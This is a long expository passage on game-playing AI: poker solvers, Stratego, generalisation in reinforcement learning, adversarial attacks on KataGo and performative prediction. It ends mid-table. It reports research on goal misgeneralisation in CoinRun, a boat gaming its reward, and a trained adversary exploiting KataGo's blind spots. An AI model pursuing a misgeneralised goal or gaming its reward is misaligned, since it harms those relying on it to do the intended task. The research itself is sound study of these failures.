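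Naive self-play in rock, paper, scissors can cycle through the three moves, with each version beating the last. Its average over one cycle is a third each, which happens to be the equilibrium of the ordinary game. If wins and losses involving scissors count double, the cycle is the same, but its average is a bad strategy, because always playing rock would gain an average of a third of a point per game against it. Regret matching takes account of the size of each gain and loss over the whole of training. Its current strategy may keep swinging between moves, but its average strategy approaches the equilibrium of this modified game, which is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

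The average approaches equilibrium because total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so regret *per round* shrinks towards zero. Suppose two copies have played many rounds, and the first has averaged *u* points per round, so the second has averaged −*u*. Suppose also that neither could have averaged more than ε better by sticking to any single strategy. Then:

- the best reply to the second player's average strategy earns at most *u* + ε
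- the best reply to the first player's average strategy earns at most −*u* + ε

These limits add up to 2ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy. As ε shrinks, the pair of averages approaches an equilibrium. The *u* cancels only because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the argument doesn't carry over to other games.

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, in 2007. It extends regret matching to games with many decisions by keeping separate regret totals for each decision point, meaning each combination of the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used a version that works roughly as follows.

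1. The program deals a hand and plays every seat with its current strategies, which are random at first.
2. It picks one player and goes back over that player's decisions. It dealt all the cards and has everybody's strategy, so it can work out what each alternative action would have earned.
3. It compares each action's result with the average result of the player's strategy at that point, and adds the difference to the action's regret.
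4. It updates the probabilities, picks another player and repeats. The average strategy over all the repetitions is the one to keep.

When Alice and Bob play their hand at random, half of Alice's bets are bluffs. Calling then earns Bob $50 on average, so he regrets folding and calls more. Bluffs start to lose money, so Alice bluffs less, which makes calling less attractive. Their average strategies converge towards Alice bluffing with half her losing hands and Bob calling half her bets.

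### Re-solving the rest of a hand during play

Full hold'em is far too large for CFR to cover directly. Earlier programs solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as the same, and similar bets as the same, but opponents could exploit these simplifications heavily. Poker results are usually measured in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Moravčík and colleagues report that four such programs, including top entrants in a 2016 competition, could each lose more than 3,000, compared with 750 for a player who folded every hand.

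Brown and Sandholm's Libratus also starts from the solution to a simplified game, which they call a blueprint. It generally follows the blueprint for the first two betting rounds, then builds a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solves it during play.

The best play from this point depends on which hands the opponent would have played this way. An opponent who has departed from the blueprint can exploit a program that assumes they followed it. To avoid this, Libratus solves a modified game in which the opponent receives a random hand and can either play on or take what that hand was worth under the blueprint. Its new strategy must therefore do about as well as the blueprint against every hand the opponent could have.

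Brown and Sandholm compared the two approaches in small poker games for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Re-solving, assuming the opponent followed the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving, with the opponent free to take the blueprint value | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

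Assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint gave the best result in one game, but in another it was almost ten times worse than not re-solving. Libratus's approach reduced exploitability at least fourfold in all three games.

Libratus also re-solves when an opponent bets an unexpected amount, such as $150 when the blueprint covers only $100 and $200. In a small test game, re-solving reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119. During its match against professionals, Libratus computed replies overnight to the unfamiliar bet sizes they had used most.

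DeepStack, which researchers in Canada and the Czech Republic developed at about the same time, has no blueprint and re-solves at every decision. It tracks how likely it would be to hold each possible hand, given how it has played, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each. It looks only a few actions ahead and then uses a value function. AlphaZero's value function takes a position and returns one number, while DeepStack's also takes the probabilities of each player's possible hands and returns a value for each hand.

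Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player program, uses a less computationally demanding way to stop its search early. It lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A lopsided strategy, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, is likely to do badly against at least one of these choices.

### Results against professionals

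The table lists each program's main match. Margins are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a core hour is one processor core running for an hour. Libratus's computing figures come from Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built the program.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin | Computing in advance | Computing during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | About 1.5 million core hours, plus graphics processors | One graphics card |
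| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists in the two-player game, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | About 15 million core hours | 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 | 12,400 core hours, about $144 | 28 cores |

DeepStack won by a larger margin than Libratus, but this doesn't show that it was stronger. Its opponents were not specialists in two-player poker, and only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands requested. After a statistical adjustment for luck, DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Its lead over the best of them was 70, which could have been chance. Libratus beat each of the four specialists it played, and its overall margin was 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $14.70 with a big blind of $100.

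Pluribus's margin, also adjusted for luck, has a standard error of 25, so the evidence that it was better than its opponents is good but not overwhelming. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won by 32 per hand, with a standard error of 15.

Pluribus is more surprising because the equilibrium guarantee fails with three or more players. A player who alone departs from an equilibrium still can't gain, but the change can move money between the others. It might cost that player $1 and an equilibrium player $5, with the $6 going to a third player. The guarantee can also fail when two players change strategy together.

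Even choosing an equilibrium becomes a problem. In an example from Brown and Sandholm, several lemonade sellers each pick a spot on a ring, trying to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and sellers aiming for different ones may end up side by side. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), Garrido-Merchán considers equilibrium an inadequate target for learning in games that aren't zero-sum.

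Brown and Sandholm therefore set out to beat professionals consistently, not to prove anything about the six-player strategy. This was probably easier in poker than in many other multiplayer games, because poker's rules forbid players to team up. Pluribus used a fixed strategy, yet its results stayed fairly steady over the 10,000 hands, which suggests that the professionals didn't find a weakness. People did learn to beat the StarCraft and Dota 2 programs after playing them more. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because those programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

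### From poker to Stratego

Libratus and Pluribus searched during matches but not while learning their blueprint strategies, so they lacked a training loop like AlphaZero's. In 2020, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook introduced ReBeL, a program with such a loop.

"Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games" uses an imaginary referee to show how a simple form of poker can be changed so that no player knows anything the others don't. Each player has one card from a deck of 52, but only the referee can see it. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities they gave for their actual card. Everybody can then update the probability that each player holds each card. The strategy is the same as in the original game.

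The state in this new game is a *public belief state*, which consists of what everybody has seen plus 104 probabilities, one per card for each player. A public belief state has a definite value in a two-player zero-sum game, so a program can search from it and train a value function on the results. Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL approaches an equilibrium in any such game. When nothing is hidden, ReBeL becomes similar to AlphaZero. It also beat a top professional at two-player hold'em with much less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs.

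DeepMind's Student of Games, published in 2023, has a similar design. It used a single method to learn chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive. It was strong at all four, though weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

Public belief states become unwieldy when players hide a lot of information. A hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Each player has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind (2022) considered tree search impractical for Stratego and built DeepNash, which chooses its moves without search.

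DeepNash damps the cycling in self-play by earning extra reward for staying close to a reference strategy, as *Stratego Master* describes. After a period of training, the new strategy becomes the reference, and the process repeats until the reference stops changing. DeepNash won 84% of its games against human experts on the online platform Gravon, where it ranked third.

Ataraxos, the program that beat a four-time world champion, reintroduced search. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained one network to choose moves and another to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the second network, simulates play after each candidate move, and averages the results. It then makes the better moves somewhat more likely. If it always picked the best one, it would become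 predictable, like someone who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

Ataraxos won 15 games against the champion, Pim Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses over three weeks, knowing that the program would not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars and used about one five-hundredth as much computation as DeepNash. The same techniques set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, so they don't depend on the game being zero-sum.

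Some games with hidden information need even fewer specialised techniques. In Generals.io, an online war game, players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by ordinary self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Hidden information in itself no longer seems to be much of an obstacle, at least when a program can practise without limit.

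### Known and unknown odds

All these games still have written rules and a result that a program can compute, and they allow unlimited practice. They also have known odds, or at least a complete list of what might be hidden. If a hold'em player has no ace, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card hands, and six of those are pairs of aces. Before any betting, the chance that the opponent has a pair of aces is therefore about 1 in 204.

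In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" for situations with measurable odds like these, and "uncertainty" for situations without them. CFR depends on risk in this sense, because the program has to deal the hidden cards in the right proportions. It doesn't need information about the opponent's strategy, because an equilibrium protects against any strategy.

A language model can help with part of this. Lehrach and colleagues, who had Gemini write game simulators, also had it write code that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. Their tests check that a guess is possible, but not that the code makes each guess as often as it should. In Alice and Bob's hand, code that passed such tests could still deal Alice the winning cards 90% of the time, and a program that practised on those deals would learn to fold too often as Bob.

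Researchers have also tried to turn conversation into a list of moves. In a 2025 experiment cited by Lehrach and colleagues, Xu and colleagues did this with Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the liars among them. They sorted the players' messages into clusters, treated each cluster as one move, and ran counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on the simplified game. Conversation in Werewolf is closer to real negotiation than betting in poker is, but the game still has fixed roles and a winner.

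Measured results outside games would be better evidence, but Sokota and colleagues tested their methods only in games. They expect the methods to be practical for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Two companies in which Brown and Sandholm have a stake, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, hold exclusive licences to most of the code behind Pluribus. The licences show some commercial interest, but not how well the code works on business problems.

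Suppose a buyer is negotiating for a family firm that is worth $5 million to her and $4 million to its owner. As in poker, both sides hide information and have reason to bluff. But the buyer has no known deck from which to calculate the chance that the owner has another offer, is ill, or would refuse any buyer who might close the factory, and she may not even think of that last possibility. She also can't repeat the negotiation a million times to learn the odds.

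The negotiation also isn't zero-sum, since a sale at $4.5 million leaves both sides half a million dollars better off. In two-player poker, an opponent's mistake can't hurt a player who uses an equilibrium strategy, but if the owner mistakes the buyer's genuine final offer for a bluff and walks away, the buyer also misses out on half a million dollars.

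## How game-trained agents fare on new levels and changed rules

The programs that beat champions at Go, poker and Stratego played them at exactly the game they had practised. Researchers have usually tested video-game agents the same way, by reporting an agent's score on the game it was trained on. An agent can score well on such a test by memorising what worked in training.

Suppose a platform game has ten levels that never change. One policy jumps whenever there is a pit just ahead. Another jumps 40, 95 and 130 steps after the start of level one, and uses similar fixed timings on every other level. Both finish all ten levels and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first. The difference would show only on a new level, so researchers can detect memorisation by holding some levels back from training and comparing an agent's scores on those with its scores on the training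 levels.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The player starts at the left of each level, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the right end. Software generates each level from a number, which allows about four billion levels. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each, and then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by the small network from DeepMind's early Atari program and by a deeper network.

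| Levels in training | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, more than many human players ever see, an agent completed nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. With the deeper network, agents trained on 4,000 levels did almost as well on new levels as on the ones they had practised. Other games required far more levels. In a simple maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the difference disappeared only when they trained on 128,000 mazes.

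*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed to train on up to 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In many of the games, adding training levels also improved scores on the training levels, probably because the easier levels taught skills that helped on the harder ones.

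The same researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, always starting from the first, as in most commercial video games. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the order. The agents had evidently learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Reinforcement learning can produce skills that carry over to new levels if the training levels are varied enough. But new levels from the same generator are a fairly easy test, because the physics, monsters and goal stay the same.

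### Small changes to Atari games

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, on the standard version of Breakout and tested it on altered versions. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. When the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels, A3C averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 if it also received information about which objects were on the screen. Their own program, the Schema Network, scored 41.4.

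The Schema Network learns small cause-and-effect rules, such as that a ball touching a brick destroys it and earns a point, and then plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Those rules still hold when the paddle is higher or a wall blocks part of the screen. A3C learns which action to take for each screen image, and these changes alter most of the images.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A3C had only 200,000 frames of practice, less than an hour of Atari play, and the researchers gave no score for it on standard Breakout, so it may have been bad at the original game too.

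Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided that problem by testing agents that had practised for 200 million frames and were good at the original games. They also made most of the games easier, so that added difficulty couldn't explain a failure. They changed the games by editing their memory during play. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they made all the cars stand still.

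Agents trained on Pong learned to use the opponent's paddle to judge the height of the ball. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse, although the ball was still visible. Maps of what the network responds to would not have revealed this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

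The researchers compared agents with about 130 people on one altered version of each of 15 games. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, and the others did worse. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped with colour changes but still had trouble with most gameplay changes.

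These figures probably overstate how fragile the agents are. The researchers chose the 15 versions partly because most agents did badly on them. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. On a broader set of about 30 alterations, IMPALA still averaged above expert human scores. But every agent also got worse on that set, and it is hard to argue that an agent understands Pong if it loses track of the ball when the opponent stops moving.

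### The moved coin

An agent that scores badly on a changed game may have lost its skill, or may still have it but be using it to do something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game CoinRun to tell these cases apart in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On the usual levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, however many levels there are. They trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places.

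The agents still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent stays competent but acts as though it had a different goal from the one in training.

Counting coins can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the moved coin in 59% of new ones. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the first agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

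Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. When they replaced the end wall with one the agent could walk through, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the value function had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall and the policy had learned to go right, but neither had learned about the coin.

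In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

The failure in CoinRun differs from that of the CoastRunners boat, which circled a lagoon for points. The boat's reward was a poor measure of racing, but CoinRun's reward was correct, so checking it for mistakes would not have helped. Langosco and colleagues think learning the wrong goal could be more dangerous than losing skill, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skill to do much greater harm in pursuit of the wrong goal.

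Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. A maze game needed more variation. The reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. In both cases, someone first had to notice which feature never varied. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the coin's position.

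### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go programs have serious blind spots even when the game stays the same. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random moves and practised first against weaker, early versions of KataGo.

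The first adversary exploited the scoring. It left a few doomed stones in KataGo's territory, and the Tromp-Taylor rules count such stones as alive. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the game were over. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and won on points. It beat KataGo this way in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

Because a Go player could dismiss that as a technicality, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and trained another adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 96% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human.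 Even with ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of games.

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the 96% figure means that KataGo's exploitability, as poker researchers measure it, is at least 0.91 points a game out of a maximum of 1.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Human experts have learned the ring attack and won with it unaided. It also works against several other Go programs.

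### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play corrects a mistake only if one copy makes it and the other exploits it. Suppose large rings appear in one game in ten million. The chance of even one appearing in four million training games is then about 33%. If one does appear, both copies use the same network, which wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. The copy that could attack it will probably play elsewhere, as will its opponent, and the training data won't show the mistake.

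Improvement makes this worse in one respect, because stronger programs stop playing the odd, inferior moves that lead to such positions. AlphaZero's method therefore concentrates practice on positions that good players reach, and an opponent willing to play badly can steer the game into other positions.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the best poker programs, is less exposed to this because its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Idealised versions of self-play have a similar guarantee, but KataGo's training does not, because its neural network has to estimate the value of positions it has never seen.

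*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes an automated search for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search tries different ball and player positions and keeps those where TiZero does worse than another policy, such as an earlier version of itself. Some of the failures it found involved the offside rule.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

The ring attack is easy to explain to a beginner, so it should be easy to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, training new adversaries against each improved program.

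| Defence | Best result for a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer adds positions from known attacks to its training | Wins 56% of games against KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds in which the adversary and KataGo train against each other in turn | Wins 42% at 65,536 positions; a different adversary wins 81% at 512, but only 4% at 4,096 |
| A transformer, the type of network behind language models, replaces the convolutional one | Wins 78% at 65,536 positions |

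KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks use small neighbourhoods to evaluate whether stones are safe, which would fail for a large ring. The third defence tested this theory with a transformer, which doesn't have that limitation, but it still lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays against itself has little need to explore.

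The first two defences worked against the attacks they were built for. KataGo's updated version never lost to the original ring adversary, but a slightly different ring, which a human would handle the same way, could beat it again. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and so loses a large area.

The results are somewhat encouraging for defenders, because the new attacks took more effort. In the nine-round contest, the attacker used 18 times as much computation as the defender. Training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually succeed. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods designed to approach an equilibrium, like the one behind the Stratego program DeepNash, but they didn't test any.

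### Nim and the odd-or-even problem

The ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudges are rare, but Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that AlphaZero's method struggles even with ordinary positions in Nim. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Nim has had a complete solution since 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing against perfect play. Otherwise there is a move that makes them all even. Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

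| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The twos column is odd. Removing two counters from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and makes every column even. The opponent's next move will make some column odd, and the first player can make every column even again each time until the counters run out.

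Neural networks find this kind of odd-or-even rule hard to learn from examples. In Nim, hiding a single heap can remove all information about who is winning, and one extra counter can reverse the answer, whereas in Go a view of most of the board is usually a decent guide to who is ahead. Being roughly right therefore doesn't help a network in Nim. Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero's method could handle boards with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, its value function did no better than guessing and its policy didn't help the search. Self-play then stalls, because the search can't improve on the network without that help.

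Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, who gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, who finds the best move in every position. In a game that starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player can win by removing the heap of two. Every later move removes a single counter, so later choices don't affect the result, and a program can become champion by memorising the first move. To be an expert, it would also have to work out whether the number of single counters left is odd or even in any position that might arise.

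AlphaZero is trained to win games, which doesn't require finding the best move in every position. Search usually makes up for the network's mistakes, but not always. In one game against the chess program Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves and still couldn't find it after examining more than a million positions. An older style of search would typically find such a mate almost at once.

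Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, publicised the study in 2026, saying that strong play doesn't prove a program has learned the underlying principle. That is fair, but Nim is an extreme case because its solution must be exact, and relatively few practical problems are like that. Programs also fail at Nim for a different reason than they lose to the ring attack. Training against more varied opponents would show a program more Nim positions, but it wouldn't make the odd-or-even rule easier for its network to represent.

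### Training across many games

Practice on a broader range of levels helps agents handle new ones, but choosing levels at random is inefficient because most are too easy or too hard. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) develops methods that choose levels automatically. One method returns to the levels where the agent's value estimates are most wrong, a sign that it still has the most to learn there. On Procgen, this significantly narrowed the gap in performance between old and new levels in 7 of the 16 games. Combining it with random alterations to the images raised that to 10.

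In 2021, DeepMind varied the games as well as the levels. Its XLand software generated three-dimensional landscapes, objects, other players and goals, and agents practised around 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. A goal might be to stand near a purple pyramid or to keep out of an opponent's sight. Each agent received its current goal as part of its input. Because the goals kept changing, an agent could not earn much reward from a single habit like going right. The trained agents made at least some progress on nearly all the new tasks that DeepMind generated for testing. They could also play simple versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which had not appeared in training.

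The 2023 successor had to work out hidden rules by experiment. For example, touching one object with another might turn both into something new. DeepMind drew the training tasks from a space of about 10^40 and used Jiang's approach to pick useful ones. After training, the network no longer changed, but its memory let it use what happened on one attempt at a task to do better on the next. On new tasks designed by hand, it improved within a few minutes, about as quickly as people did.

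This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce more than specialists. Still, XLand's agents had the same controls and physics in every task, and software written by people determined what kinds of rules could exist. The agents needed billions of steps of practice to become fast learners within those limits.

### Language models on unfamiliar games

Language models are also trained broadly, but on text about nearly everything. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well they handle small interactive games they haven't seen before. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the benchmark's purpose as making agents "adapt on the fly". Players get no instructions for any of the 135 games, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

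In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz reports ARC Prize's results for two models from the spring of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, compared with 100% for people.

Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on first sight, so the human score of 100% isn't the score of an average person. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a good human player gets only 1% of the credit for a level, so a model could finish quite a few levels and still score close to zero. The results show that the models of early 2026, despite their broad knowledge, were far less efficient than humans at learning a new game. They are weak evidence about the models of December, because both companies have released stronger ones since.

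### Reinforcement learning or narrow training worlds

The CoinRun results suggest that reinforcement learning is not the only cause of these failures. Training on more levels, with no other change to the algorithm or network, raised the share of new levels completed from 67% to 98%. Placing the coin at random in one training level out of fifty did much to correct the agent's goal, again with the same algorithm. The XLand results suggest that varied training also helps when the games themselves vary.

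But reinforcement learning does add problems of its own. If two policies earn the same reward, an agent can settle on whichever is easier to learn. People who play Freeway already know what roads and cars are, which rules out many odd strategies from the start. In self-play, the program's own choices also determine what it practises, so KataGo could play millions of games under fixed rules and still not learn about rings. In Nim, a third cause is the network, which would probably have trouble with odd-or-even rules under other training methods too.

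Narrow training seems to be the largest of these causes, and it's the one developers know best how to fix, provided they can write software to generate the variety. They can easily produce another 10,000 levels of CoinRun, but nobody can generate that many realistic versions of a country whose laws and habits are changing.

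## Changing rules, reacting people and disputed goals in business and politics

Agents have failed on versions of Breakout and Pong that researchers altered. In business and politics, the participants themselves change the rules. They also react to predictions about them, and they often want different things from the same law or company.

### Players who can change the rules

US senators can change the rules they compete under, which chess players can't do during a game. Until November 2013, ending debate on a nominee took 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators could block a federal judge. The majority then lowered the threshold to a simple majority for most nominations, and in 2017 a later majority did the same for the Supreme Court. A program trained on earlier records would have learned, correctly, that a party with 45 seats could block a judge, but its value function would have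 been wrong once the rule changed.

New competitors can also make past data a poor guide to the future. New York required a permit for each yellow taxi and limited them to about 13,500. Around 2014, the permits sold for more than $1 million each. Drivers for Uber and similar companies didn't need one, and by 2018 some permits sold for less than $200,000. The records of past sales were accurate, but they came from a market in which passengers had few alternatives.

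Contracts let players change each other's rewards. If a supplier gains $300 by delivering late, a contract with a $500 late fee makes punctual delivery the better choice. A program that had learned the supplier's habits before the contract would then predict its deliveries poorly.

Players can also form coalitions, which the rules of poker forbid. Suppose three parties must divide $100 million of public money, and any two of them have enough votes to pass a budget. Parties A and B agree on $50 million each. Party C then offers A $60 million and keeps $40 million, so A switches sides. B can now make C a better offer, and so on. No division is stable, because at least one party always gets something, and the other two could exclude it and share its money. Real parties often stop bargaining because they value a reputation for keeping their word, but that depends on their history, not on the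 rules of the vote.

Changing the rules could be treated as another move in a larger game. The philosopher Peter Suber invented such a game, Nomic, in 1982. Players take turns proposing changes to the rules, including those on voting and winning. A program could practise legislative procedure by playing Nomic, but there is no list of laws worth proposing, so it would still need to think of them itself.

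### Forecasts that change what they predict

In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adjust to the policy. For example, unemployment had often been lower in years when inflation was higher, so a government might let inflation rise to create jobs. But once workers expect higher inflation, they ask for higher pay to match it, and firms have no more reason to hire than before. The old pattern depended on workers not expecting the inflation.

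The investor George Soros used the term "reflexivity" for a related process in financial markets. People's beliefs about a market change the market, which then changes their beliefs. If banks expect house prices to rise, they lend more freely, buyers bid more, and prices rise. The rise makes the banks more confident, until too many borrowers can't repay.

Soros's idea is loose, but Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the interaction between forecasts and outcomes a precise form. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant may not repay a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant less likely to repay. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model's predictions. A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if

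θ\* = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θ\*)

In words, after everybody has reacted to a stable model, retraining it on the new data gives the same model back.

Suppose a local news site forecasts how many thousand drivers will queue for petrol tomorrow. Ten thousand would go anyway, and every two drivers in the forecast bring out one more, because people fear a shortage:

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

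The site starts with a forecast of 0, and 10 thousand drivers turn up. It retrains and forecasts 10, so 15 thousand turn up. A forecast of 15 brings 17.5 thousand, and with more retraining the forecast approaches 20, where it is correct (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20). Each round multiplies the distance from 20 by the coefficient, here 0.5. Other coefficients give different results.

| Coefficient | Outcomes in successive rounds | What happens |
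|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Never settles |

The negative coefficient is like the effect of a traffic forecast that leads drivers to stay at home. With a coefficient above one, each forecast leads so many more people to drive that the next forecast has to be higher, until the town runs out of cars or petrol.

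Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. In the petrol example, the coefficient must lie between −1 and 1. The proof also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But drivers who have experienced one false shortage may ignore the next forecast, which changes the coefficient. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the framework assumes people's responses are smooth instead of modelling what each person wants. Bank runs fit this assumption poorly, because slightly gloomier forecasts may have no effect until one triggers mass withdrawals.

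Even a stable model may not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers for their formulas, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a forecaster trained only to reduce error can do so by making people more predictable.

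*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which repeated retraining settles on the model with the highest error of all.

Opponents in self-play also react to the program, but a day of play can produce millions of their reactions, while a government sees the response to a new tax only once.

### Voters who rank the options differently

Suppose a town can afford new roads, better schools or a tax cut, and its voters fall into three groups of equal size.

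| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
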